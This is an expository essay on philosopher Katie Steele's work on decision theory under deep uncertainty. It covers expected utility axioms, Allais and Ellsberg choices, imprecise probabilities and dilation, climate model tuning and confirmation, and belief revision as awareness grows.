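# Katie Steele on precaution and decisions under deep uncertainty

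## Steele's career and the theory of rational choice she starts from

Katie Steele is a philosopher at the Australian National University (ANU). She studies how people should reason and choose under what is usually called deep uncertainty, when they cannot put trustworthy probabilities on what might happen or have not thought of some of the relevant possibilities. Many of her examples come from environmental policy, where people often have to decide before the science is settled. Her field is normative decision theory, which concerns how a person's beliefs, values and choices ought to fit together, rather than how people in fact choose.

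According to her ANU profile, Steele earned a mathematics degree in 1999 and a master's in philosophy in 2003, both at the University of Queensland, and a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Sydney in 2007. She then held a research fellowship at the Australian Centre of Excellence for Risk Analysis and taught at the London School of Economics from 2008 to 2016 before moving to ANU. She co-edits the journal *Economics & Philosophy*, and the Australian Academy of the Humanities elected her a fellow in November 2024. She describes her subject on her Institute for Futures Studies page as practical reasoning and rational inference, particularly under "severe uncertainty", and the intersection of science and policy.

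### The moth and the cactus

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson introduce the standard theory through a conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. Prickly pear, a cactus not native to her country, is spreading. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep spending all her resources on uprooting the plants by hand. She has to choose without knowing whether the moth will wipe out the cactus. The example is based on Australia's release of such a moth in the 1920s, which did wipe out the cactus.

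She needs numerical credences and utilities. A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Her credence that the moth will eat the cactus if she releases it is 0.9. A utility measures how much she values an outcome. The book gives no utilities, so suppose she assigns 10 to eradication, −1 to a failed release (the cactus thrives and she has wasted resources) and 0 to the status quo.

| | Moth eats the cactus (credence 0.9) | Moth leaves it alone (credence 0.1) | Expected utility |
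|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | 10 | −1 | 8.9 |
| Keep uprooting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by that outcome's probability. Releasing the moth has an expected utility of (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −1) = 8.9, against 0 for carrying on as before, so she should release it. The same conclusion holds for any credence *p* in the moth's success above 1/11, or about 9%, because the expected utility of the release is 11*p* − 1.

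That threshold also gives the utilities their meaning. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured strength of desire by asking what gamble a person would regard as exactly as good as a sure thing. Scoring the three outcomes 10, 0 and −1 means that she would be indifferent between the status quo and a lottery with a 1/11 chance of eradication and a 10/11 chance of a failed release. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so only the relative distances between outcomes matter.

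The calculation assumes that her credence about the moth's appetite does not depend on whether she releases it. This assumption fails for some decisions. A smoker deciding whether to quit, for example, cannot treat "I live to eighty" as a fixed state of the world, because quitting changes how likely it is.

One argument that credences should obey the laws of probability is based on betting. It assumes that a person's credence in a claim sets the price she would pay for a bet on it. In Hajek's example, a credence of one half in heads makes a $1 bet on heads worth 50 cents to her. Suppose the conservationist has credence 0.9 that the moth will eat the cactus and 0.3 that it will not. She will pay 90 cents for a $1 bet that it will and 30 cents for a $1 bet that it won't. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so she spends $1.20 to receive $1 whatever the moth does. Philosophers call this a Dutch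 book, a set of bets that a person finds individually fair but that together guarantee a loss. Credences that obey the laws of probability never expose her to one. Some philosophers dislike resting a claim about belief on money. They argue instead that for any credences that break these laws, some alternative set that obeys them would be closer to the truth however the world turned out.

### The axioms and what they prove

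The reason to rank options by a weighted average is less obvious. One defence is that over many independent repetitions, a person would get roughly the average. This gives little support for using the average when someone releases a moth only once. The more ambitious defence starts from rules for preferences. Steele and Stefánsson build the whole theory this way in *Decision Theory* (2015), their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which they last revised in August 2025.

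Completeness is the rule that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity is the rule that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. A preference relation that satisfies both rules is an ordering. Independence is the rule that if two gambles share the same chance of the same prize, the shared part should not affect which gamble she prefers. Continuity is the rule that no outcome is so terrible that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability. The entry points out that the many people who balk at continuity will still cross a road to pick up a $10 note, and so accept a tiny chance of death.

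In their representation theorem, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four conditions if and only if she always ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. They took the probabilities in each lottery as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage dropped that assumption and derived the person's probabilities, as well as her utilities, from her preferences. For example, if she would rather stake a given prize on heads than on tails, she evidently thinks heads more likely.

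Such a theorem shows that anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, so the case for expected utility can be no stronger than the case for the axioms. It does not show that the conservationist should release the moth, or that 0.9 is a sensible credence. Steele and Stefánsson treat the theory as one of internal consistency, and they acknowledge that this guarantees little. A person who is nearly certain that the moon is made of green cheese can satisfy every axiom if her other beliefs are consistent with that one.

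Savage's version also has an internal problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes at length. His outcomes must include everything that matters to the chooser, so "I drink lemonade" has to become "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But his proof also requires her to have preferences over every possible pairing of outcomes with states of the world, including an act that delivers lemonade-in-hot-weather when it is cold. Richard Jeffrey's later theory avoids such impossible acts by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, though preferences alone may then no longer determine a single set of credences. *Beyond Uncertainty* follows Jeffrey. It adopts the orthodox theory for simplicity and tells readers not to take this as "strong endorsement".

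Transitivity is much easier to defend than completeness. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to swap C for B, B for A and A for C, which leaves her with what she started with and less money. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a more general version, in which the person ends up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices were coming. Completeness is open to doubt because a person may be unable to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the comparisons she makes but does not require her to make them all. They ask only that she could make the missing comparisons without contradicting herself.

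### Three ways of not knowing

Von Neumann and Morgenstern modelled situations like roulette, where a player can work out the chances from the wheel. Such situations are rare outside casinos. Even a mountaineer with excellent weather records has to judge whether they apply to the mountain today, so her probabilities are partly subjective. Savage and Jeffrey allow for this, but in the standard form of the theory she still assigns one definite probability to each possibility.

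Sometimes the evidence does not support a single probability. Suppose the conservationist has only a few conflicting trials of the moth on other plants, and can say only that its chance of success is between 5% and 90%. Imprecise probabilities represent her state of mind with a set of probability functions instead of a single one, and the worse her evidence, the wider the set. On the utilities above, the release then scores anywhere from −0.45 to 8.9. It scores higher than the status quo on some functions in the set and lower on others, so she has no settled preference between the two. Her preferences are therefore incomplete, which is different from being indifferent between the options.

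In both situations she at least has the right list of possibilities. With limited awareness, the list is incomplete. She may never have considered that the moth could eat native plants and become a pest itself, and adjusting the 0.9 would not correct that omission.

### Plans that come apart

If the axioms are open to doubt, anyone who wants to relax the theory has to decide which to give up. Steele took up that question in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (*Theory and Decision*, 2010), where she compares two rivals to expected utility by examining what happens when choices are made in sequence. Cumulative prospect theory, which began as a description of how people behave, gives up independence. The philosopher Isaac Levi's theory, which uses sets of probabilities, gives up at least the ordering condition.

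In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais made a pattern of choices like this one famous. Offered a 10% chance of $5 million or an 11% chance of $1 million, a person takes the 10% chance because the odds are nearly the same and the prize is far bigger. Offered $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million, she takes the certain million because she dreads leaving with nothing. Many people share both preferences and see nothing wrong with them.

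The two choices can be put on one timeline. One of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. If its number is between 12 and 100, she gets nothing and the game ends. If it is between 1 and 11, she can take a sure $1 million or gamble on the number being 10 or lower, which would win her $5 million. Before the draw, a plan to gamble gives her a 10% chance of $5 million and a plan to play safe gives her an 11% chance of $1 million, so she plans to gamble. But if she gets to choose, she compares a certain $1 million with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and abandons the plan, even though she has learned nothing she hadn't allowed for. An expected-utility maximiser cannot reverse her plan in this way, because the early comparison is the later one with both sides multiplied by 0.11.

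In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond builds a general argument on cases like this. He imposes two main conditions. The consequences a person selects must not depend on how the decision tree is drawn, and her choices in the later part of a tree must match what she would choose if she faced that part alone. In the ticket game, the first condition makes choosing before the draw equivalent to choosing after it. The second makes choosing after the draw equivalent to a plain choice between the certain million and the gamble. So her two Allais preferences must agree. Hammond derives both an ordering and independence from these conditions, and by adding continuity he derives the whole of expected utility theory.

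Steele criticises this argument and formulates a related one, in the style of a Dutch book spread over time, that she thinks better achieves Hammond's aims. A defender of the Allais preferences can deny that the shape of a decision tree is irrelevant, and object that Hammond has assumed independence in his premises. A sure loss of money is harder to dismiss, because the chooser herself regards it as a loss.

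The ticket game can produce one. Suppose the chooser foresees that she will change her mind, and before the draw someone offers to bind her to the gamble for $1,000. She knows that if she stays free she will take the safe million, which gives her an 11% chance of $1 million overall. She prefers the 10% chance of $5 million that the gamble would give her, and she pays if she prefers it by enough to cover the fee.

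| Strategy | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to be bound to the gamble | $4,999,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Stay free, then gamble | $5,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Stay free, then play safe | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Whichever ticket is drawn, she ends up $1,000 worse off than if she had stayed free and gambled. That strategy was open to her, but she could not trust herself to carry it out.

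A person with incomplete preferences can lose money too. She might have no preference between a holiday and a painting, and still have none when someone adds $100 to the holiday. She may then swap the holiday plus $100 for the painting, and the painting for the holiday alone, losing $100. Her preferences allow these swaps but don't require them. If sure losses of this sort disqualify a theory, that counts against both rivals and favours expected utility.

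Some theorists disagree. They read the $1,000 as a price she is willing to pay to avoid new information or extra options, and see nothing self-defeating in it. Steele argues that readers who take that view should turn to the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who held in 1988 that giving up independence leads to a kind of incoherence that giving up ordering does not. Cubitt's *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory* (1996) later gave some general support for treating the two axioms separately, by showing that different requirements on sequential choice underlie each. Seidenfeld's argument drew several objections. Steele thinks both its critics and its supporters misplaced its crux, which is how to model a future choice between branches when the chooser is indifferent between them. She finds the argument much more persuasive once one understands this.

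Changing one number in the ticket game shows the difficulty. At the later point the Allais chooser prefers a sure $1 million to the gamble, so some smaller sum, say $900,000, will leave her exactly indifferent. If the game offers that sum instead of the million, she will not care at the later point which of the two she gets, but before the draw she strictly prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $900,000. The value to her of entering the game therefore depends on which branch she would take, and her preferences at the later point do not determine that. The problem never arises for an expected-utility maximiser, because if two branches are equal for her at the later point, they are equal from the start.

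Levi's chooser may reach a point where two branches are both permissible because her probabilities do not favour either, but she is not indifferent between them. If $1,000 were added to one branch, someone who had been indifferent would now prefer it, while she might still have no preference. Because she never treated the branches as equal in value, she is not inconsistent if she evaluates them differently at the start of the tree.

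Steele also considers how one might resist Seidenfeld's conclusions. Of the several ways offered in the wider debate, the most direct is to insist that a rational person sticks to her plan. In *Dynamic Decision Theory* (2012), Steele contrasts this "resolute" approach, on which past plans count as well as future prospects, with the orthodox "sophisticated" one, on which a person predicts her later choices and works backwards from them. Edward McClennen defended preferences that violate independence on resolute grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that if keeping to a plan matters to a person, her later preferences should already reflect that, and if it does not matter, it is hard to see what choosing against her own preference would amount to.

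A narrower reply accepts sophisticated choice but adds that when she is indifferent at the later point, she does whatever she planned, which is no worse by her own lights at the time. This settles the $900,000 case but not the original one, where she strictly prefers the safe million and still abandons her plan. Alternatively, she can redescribe the outcomes. Walking away with nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than ordinary nothing, because of the regret, and once the description includes the regret, her preferences no longer violate independence. But redescription can make almost any set of preferences satisfy independence, and a theory that nobody can violate gives no guidance.

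None of these replies seems strong enough to show that the two axioms are equally well supported, so incomplete preferences still look like the easier of the two departures from expected utility to defend. This helps anyone who doubts that evidence always supports precise probabilities. Bradley and Stefansson observe, however, that while the early disputes about sequential choice concerned the Allais preferences, more recent ones involve applying similar tests to the Ellsberg paradox, in which people avoid bets whose odds they do not know.

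## Imprecise probabilities and the evidence from climate models

The economist Daniel Ellsberg published his paradox in 1961. In it, an urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble at random, and each of the four bets below pays 1 if it wins.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
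| I | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| II | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, each time picking the bet whose odds they know. No single credence in blue fits both choices. Someone who prefers I to II must think red more likely than blue, but someone who prefers IV to III must think the opposite, since III and IV both pay on yellow. A set of probability functions describes the situation better. All of them give red a probability of 1/3, while the probability they give blue ranges from 0 to 2/3.

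Seamus Bradley, who has written several papers with Steele, notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) that not everyone draws this lesson. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people in the laboratory are following a habit that is sensible in ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet probably knows something about the odds. Some experiments also find the Ellsberg pattern less often than the textbooks suggest.

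### Why thin evidence may call for a set

The case for using sets of probabilities depends on more than how people bet. Bradley asks what credence anyone should have that the global temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone who answers 0.75 would struggle to explain why it should not be 0.7497.

Suppose someone has watched a hundred tosses of one coin, about half of them heads, and has never seen a second coin tossed. If they must give a single probability of heads for each coin, they will probably say 0.5 both times. But they have a lot of evidence that the first coin's chance of heads is a half, while they just have no reason to favour either side of the second. The philosopher James Joyce argues that a model of belief should record this difference. A set of probabilities can do so, with only 0.5 for the first coin and a wide range for the second.

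Defenders of precise credences reply that they can record it too. One more head will hardly move her credence about the familiar coin but will move her credence about the new one a good deal. Bradley accepts this but points out that the difference gives her no reason to prefer betting on the familiar coin, because expected utility theory still ranks the two bets equally.

A set of probabilities can also be too wide to be useful. Suppose someone's credence in a hypothesis covers everything from 0 to 1, and she then finds evidence that is nine times likelier if the hypothesis is true. Credences of 0 and 1 don't change, and the values in between still fill the whole range, so she has learned nothing. If her credence had ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the same evidence would have moved the range to roughly 0.5 to 0.99. Susanna Rinard concludes that the full range is never a legitimate state of belief.

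### Choosing with a set

Maximin expected utility is the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. In Ellsberg's case it yields the common choices, I over II and IV over III, because the lowest expected utility is 1/3 for I, 0 for II, 2/3 for IV and 1/3 for III.

Levi's rule is more permissive. It allows any option that has the highest expected utility on at least one probability function in the set. Bet I beats bet II if the probability of blue is below 1/3, and bet II beats bet I if it is above 1/3, so she may choose either. She may also choose either bet III or bet IV.

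Steele discusses Levi's treatment of the Ellsberg paradox in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007). She argues that sets of probability functions can make the Ellsberg choices rationally permissible, but only if the belief itself is indeterminate. If the chooser had a precise credence in blue but could not tell what it was, a single probability function would have to support both choices, and none does.

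Levi's rule permits choosing I and IV, but it equally permits II and III, so it does not by itself account for a preference for I and IV. Levi therefore adds a tie-breaker that lets the chooser turn to security when several options are permissible, for instance by taking the one with the best worst case. He considers this addition innocuous. Steele finds such a two-stage rule very plausible, but argues that it departs further from expected utility theory than merely violating the ordering axiom would.

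The table suggests why. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and changing that shared payoff to 1 turns them into III and IV. Someone who reliably picks I from the first pair and IV from the second reverses her choice because of a payoff that both bets in each pair share, which independence forbids. So the tie-breaker brings back violations of independence, which was the harder axiom to give up according to the sequential-choice arguments.

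### Dilation

Learning can make imprecise credences less precise. For example, a person might have a credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads, and a credence ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 in an unrelated claim X about which she knows little, such as that a certain river once flowed west. A geologist who knows whether X is true tosses the coin out of her sight and tells her only whether "heads if and only if X" is true. That statement is true if the coin landed heads and X is true, or if the coin landed tails and X is false.

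| Probability of X | Heads, before the answer | Heads, after "yes" | Heads, after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If a probability function gives X the probability *x*, then heads and X are both true with probability 0.5*x*, and tails and not-X are both true with probability 0.5(1 − *x*). These add up to 0.5, the probability of a "yes". The probability of heads given "yes" is therefore 0.5*x*/0.5, or *x*, and given "no" it is 1 − *x*. Whichever answer she gets, her credence in heads spreads from exactly 0.5 to the range 0.1–0.9, an effect called dilation.

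Roger White, who brought such cases to philosophers' attention in 2010, thinks they expose a defect in imprecise credences. The answer seems to be irrelevant to the coin. And if she knows that her credence in heads will range from 0.1 to 0.9 tomorrow whatever happens, it is odd for it to be 0.5 today.

The charge of irrelevance is the easier one to answer. The geologist's answer is irrelevant to heads only if X has a probability of exactly 0.5, and she has not settled on that. Pedersen and Wheeler point out in *Demystifying Dilation* that dilation cannot occur if she knows that the evidence is independent of the claim. In every row of the table, today's 0.5 is the average of the two later values. The two later states have the same range but still differ, because the function that gives heads 0.9 after "yes" gives it 0.1 after "no". Seamus Bradley and Steele, among others, conclude that the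 whole set of functions represents a person's belief, and that the range for any one claim leaves out information.

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* (2014), Bradley and Steele examined two ways of avoiding dilation. One is to change the standard updating rule, which updates each function in the set separately. They rejected this, and repeated in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that dilation is not a good reason to abandon the rule. The other is to treat any set that dilates as unreasonable. But in this example that would forbid her to be sure about the coin while unsure about the river, which seems a sensible combination.

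In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), Gong and Meng show that whether credences dilate in a coin case depends on the updating rule. They tie the choice of rule to an assumption about how information came to be missing. They add that anyone who dislikes dilation should be just as uneasy about its opposite, in which credences become more precise whatever one learns.

### Paying not to know

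Dilation can also make her willing to pay to avoid free evidence. Someone offers her a bet that pays 1 on heads and costs 0.4. Before the geologist speaks, it is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so she would take it. After either answer, its expected value runs from −0.3 to 0.5. A maximin chooser would then decline, because −0.3 is worse than the 0 she gets by declining. She can foresee that listening will leave her with 0 instead of a bet worth 0.1, so she would pay up to 0.1 not to hear the answer.

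I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this cannot happen to an expected-utility maximiser with a single probability function. By free evidence he meant evidence that costs nothing and leaves the options and the value of their outcomes unchanged. Learning the murderer's name before reading a novel would not qualify, because it spoils the book. Suppose she gives X a probability of 0.9. After "yes" the bet is worth 0.5, so she takes it, and after "no" it is worth −0.3, so she declines. The two answers are equally likely, so listening before she decides is worth 0.25 on average, compared with 0.1 for betting without listening. In general, choosing the best option for each answer does at least as well on average as choosing one option for all of them.

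That makes the maximin result look paradoxical, because by every function in the set, listening and then making the choice that function ranks best is at least as good as not listening. Bradley and Steele explain it by picturing the set as a committee, with one function per member. Each member would be glad to listen if she alone were placing the bet. But the committee decides by the lowest estimate, so one pessimist will always be able to block the bet. Knowing that, every member votes not to listen. Odysseus reasons similarly when he has his crew tie him to the mast, because he can predict what he would do if left free.

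More permissive rules give a milder result. Bradley and Steele concentrate on one that excludes an option only if some alternative has a higher expected utility on every probability function. In ordinary cases it permits the same options as Levi's rule. Under this rule she may bet or decline after either answer, so she does not know beforehand which she will do. On the function that gives X 0.9, listening is worth 0.25 if she then bets only after "yes", and −0.15 if she bets only after "no". Paying 0.05 to stay ignorant is worth 0.05. Because this lies between the two values for listening, neither listening nor paying is clearly better, and the rule permits both.

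Bradley and Steele prove that, under this rule, listening to free evidence is always permissible. After each answer, she might choose whatever is best on a given function. By Good's theorem, doing so is at least as good on that function as not listening, so not listening can never be the only permissible choice. They also argue that every plausible rule for imprecise beliefs, including this one, sometimes permits her to pay to avoid free evidence. They therefore give up the principle that paying to avoid it is always irrational, and keep a weaker one, that avoiding it should never be the only permissible choice. Maximin violates even the weaker principle. It also keeps the ordering axiom by giving up independence, which Steele's earlier work on sequential choice had already given reason to avoid.

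Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, would say that a mere permission is not good enough. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), he argued that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. In a version of his example, a person can accept or decline each of two bets, offered in turn, on a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If the person's credence in heads runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected value of each bet runs from −7.5 to 12.5, so a permissive rule allows declining both, even though accepting both would guarantee a gain of 5.

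Elga originally held that no rule for imprecise credences could forbid her to decline both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, and Sahlin and Weirich, in a separate paper, pointed out that this was a mistake, and Elga acknowledged it in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. For example, a maximin chooser who looks ahead sees that if she takes the first bet she will want the second, which would turn a possible loss into a certain gain of 5. So she takes both, and maximin passes this test even though it fails the free-evidence test.

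In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele still defend the permissive rules. They think someone who follows one can make reasonable sequences of decisions, even though the rule allows her to decline both bets. They add that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that a person can rank all goods, which seems too strong.

A critic can reply that money is not like a holiday and a painting. Someone who cares only about dollars, and values each one equally, is considering a single good, and declining both bets leaves her with $5 less for certain than accepting both. This seems right, and it is a serious objection to the permissive rules, but it does not show that the problem lies in her credences. Even the most permissive rule would require her to accept the two bets as a package, because the package is better on every probability function. The problem arises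 because she decides on one bet at a time and cannot commit to the other.

In *Making climate decisions* (2015), Steele and Richard Bradley (not Seamus Bradley) survey the wider range of rules. One widely agreed constraint is never to choose an option that does worse than another on every admissible function. They call maximin "arguably much too cautious". A softer version weighs the lowest expected utility against the highest. After the geologist's answer, an agent using this rule would take the coin bet if she gave its lowest expected utility less than 62.5% of the weight. Other rules give more weight to better-supported functions, or favour options with tolerable results across a wide range of estimates. The paper does not endorse any one rule. It also discusses settling on precise numbers, as John Broome recommends, and postponing part of the decision, for example by building a low sea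 wall that engineers can raise later.

### Tuning and testing on the same data

All these rules start from a set of probabilities. In climate policy, much of the information behind that set comes from models, so it matters how far past data can support a model. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, address the worry that modellers use the same data twice. Modellers cannot work out every quantity from basic physics. Aerosols, for example, are small particles that on the whole cool the planet, but scientists do not know by how much, partly because they do not understand well how the particles change clouds. So modellers try various values and keep those that make the model best fit the temperature record, a practice known as calibration or tuning. Many climate scientists hold that counting this fit in the model's favour would be double-counting, and that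 testing the model requires separate data.

Steele and Werndl reply that, on a Bayesian account of evidence, there is nothing wrong with using the same data to calibrate a model and to confirm it. Data support one hypothesis over another to the extent that they are more probable if the first is true than if the second is. For a model with several possible settings, the relevant likelihood is the average of the likelihoods under each setting, weighted by how plausible each setting was before the data were considered.

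| | Likelihood of the data, setting 1 | Likelihood of the data, setting 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The data favour Model A over Model B by 0.5 to 0.2, or 2.5 to 1. They also favour A's first setting over its second by 4 to 1. If all four combinations of model and setting start with a credence of 0.25, a single update raises the credence in Model A from 0.5 to about 0.71, and the credence in A with its first setting from 0.25 to about 0.57. The modeller has both tuned and tested the model while using the data only once.

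A model can also gain support because the settings that fit the data were more plausible beforehand. If each model had one setting with a likelihood of 0.8 and another with a likelihood of 0.2, but the better-fitting setting had a prior probability of 0.9 in Model A and 0.1 in Model B, the average likelihoods would be 0.74 and 0.26. The data would then favour Model A by nearly 3 to 1.

Some climate scientists already reason like this, though they may not use the same terms. Harvey and Kaufmann (2002) compared models that included both natural and human influences on the climate with models that included only human ones. The models that best fit past temperatures all included both. The same comparison narrowed the estimated range for the cooling effect of aerosols from 0–3 watts per square metre to 0–1.5. Steele and Werndl treat this as a legitimate case of double-counting.

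The philosopher John Worrall has objected that data used to fix the details of a theory support only the detailed version, not the general theory. When the general theory also seems to gain support, he thinks some of the data fixed the details and the rest tested the theory. Steele and Werndl answer that splitting the data this way can discard information about the settings, and that the Bayesian calculation uses all of the data for both purposes.

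Overfitting is a more serious difficulty. A model with enough adjustable settings can match almost any record, including its random noise, and then predict badly. Steele and Werndl deliberately set this problem aside by comparing models with the same number of adjustable parameters. Averaging the likelihood over a model's settings gives some protection. Suppose Model C has ten equally plausible settings, one with a likelihood of 0.9 and nine with 0.01 each. Its best setting fits better than anything in the table, but its average is only 0.099, so Model A is favoured over it by about 5 to 1. However, this protection depends on the prior weights, and a modeller may have little basis for choosing them when a quantity is poorly understood.

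Other statistical methods deal with overfitting more directly. In cross-validation, a modeller tunes the model on part of the data, scores it on the rest, and repeats this with different splits. In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, Steele and Werndl (2016) accept that this method partly supports the intuition in favour of separate data. In *Model-Selection Theory*, they conclude that a flat ban on double-counting is too crude, and that its defenders must revise either its scope or its simplicity, depending on their account of confirmation. Mathias Frisch, who is more sympathetic to the climate scientists, sets out conditions in *A Philosopher’s Look at Model-Tuning* (2014) under which a successful prediction supports a model more than a match obtained by tuning. The 2013 argument therefore defeats a blanket ban on double-counting, but it does not show that a tuned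 fit supports a model as much as a successful prediction does.

Steele and Werndl also describe several ways past data can fail to support a model, and using separate data would not fix any of them. For example, the data may already have shaped the prior probabilities. A detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an earring at the scene cannot then cite the earring as further evidence against her. In the example above, counting the same data again would inflate 2.5 to 1 into 6.25 to 1.

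The past may also be a poor guide to the future. David Stainforth and colleagues argued in 2007 that forecasts concern a state the climate has never been in. Scientists test whether a model is adequate for some purpose, such as predicting the change in average temperature over fifty years to within half a degree. If a model's future accuracy is independent of how well it matched the past, the data are equally likely under every hypothesis about the future and do not support any one over the others.

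Finally, Model A can fit the data better than Model B and still be inadequate. To know whether the data raise confidence in Model A overall, a scientist has to compare it with every alternative, including those that nobody has formulated. Steele and Werndl represent these with a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". If the data had a probability of 0.9 under the catch-all, they would favour the catch-all over Model A, while still favouring Model A over Model B. But it is hard to say how likely the data are under a hypothesis that nobody can specify. In 2003, Reto Knutti and colleagues seemed to think that their model's good fit raised confidence in its forecasts to 2100. If Stainforth and colleagues are right about how little scientists know of the alternatives, the good fit did not raise confidence in those forecasts.

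## Reasoning about possibilities nobody has thought of

A scientist who adds "none of the above" to a list of climate models knows that the list may be incomplete. People often don't realise that they may have missed a possibility until someone mentions one. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) ask how a person's credences should change when they become aware of a new possibility. Their book *Beyond Uncertainty* develops the paper's argument and then discusses people who suspect in advance that they have missed something.

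In their book, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Limited awareness therefore includes forgetfulness as well as gaps in scientific knowledge. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who chose it over imported coal did not consider greenhouse gases, because hardly anyone knew that burning coal could change the climate. Someone who forgets about her health when comparing careers, by contrast, could easily have thought of it. Steele and Stefánsson treat the two cases alike because in both, the possibility plays no part in the decision.

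### Adding possibilities and splitting them

Their main example is a tenant who is considering buying a flat because she has heard her rent might go up. At first she considers two possibilities: the rent rises, or it stays the same or falls. Then she realises that the landlord might sell, which would leave her homeless if she had gone on renting. This is awareness growth by expansion, because the new possibility is inconsistent with both old ones. Next she hears that the central bank may raise interest rates, which would affect her mortgage. This is growth by refinement, because it splits possibilities she had already considered into versions with and without higher interest rates.

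Some philosophers treat expansion as a kind of refinement too. On their approach, the tenant's list always had an "anything else" entry, which included the landlord's sale. Steele and Stefánsson object to a catch-all meant to cover every possibility she has missed. To make sense of it, she would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, so that she could subtract the ones she can name. It is hard to see how she could have that. A theorist who knows more than she does could add the catch-all and give it a credence of zero. But Steele and Stefánsson want to describe her reasoning as she sees it, and if she has no idea that anything is missing, a catch-all plays no part in that reasoning. In their own model, her possibilities are combinations of the simple claims she is aware of, so the whole set changes whenever she becomes aware of a new claim.

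### Keeping the old ratios

Bayesian theory already has a rule, called conditionalisation, for learning that something one had considered is true. Someone who learns that a fair die landed on an even number drops 1, 3 and 5, and goes on treating 2, 4 and 6 as equally likely. The rule is conservative, because she changes only what the news bears on. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a counterpart for awareness growth, which they named Reverse Bayesianism. Let A and B be simple, mutually inconsistent propositions that a person already had in mind and thought possible. Then

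P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B)

where P gives her credences before her awareness grows and P⁺ gives them afterwards. Suppose the tenant had a credence of 0.6 in a rent rise and 0.4 in the same or lower rent. If she now gives a sale 0.2, the rule shrinks the other two to 0.48 and 0.32, which keeps them at three to two.

Karni and Vierø derived the rule from preferences. They assumed that becoming aware of new consequences doesn't change a person's preferences when she considers only the old states of the world. Suppose the tenant would rather bet on a rent rise than against one, given that the landlord keeps the flat. She seems to have no reason to switch when she hears that he might sell it. In their model, the states added when awareness expands are always inconsistent with the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible under restrictions like this, but argue that it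 fails as a general requirement of rationality.

In one of their counterexamples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. If his credence was 0.8 that they were having an affair and 0.1 that they were just warm friends, reverse Bayesianism requires him to go on thinking an affair eight times as likely as friendship, however plausible he finds the party. But a party would explain what he saw without an affair, so it is reasonable for the ratio to fall.

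The party example involves expansion, but the rule also fails for refinement. A woman knows that her local cinema is showing a film in French or German, and she thinks it equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that it matters whether the language is simple or difficult, because her French and German are poor. She considers the cinema's owner simple-minded, so she expects simple language, which she associates with thrillers. Suppose she gives simple language a credence of 0.8, and thinks a thriller 70% likely if the language is simple and 30% likely if it is difficult. Her credence in a thriller is now (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.62. The ratio of her credence in a thriller to her credence in a comedy has risen from 1 to about 1.6, although nobody has told her anything about the film.

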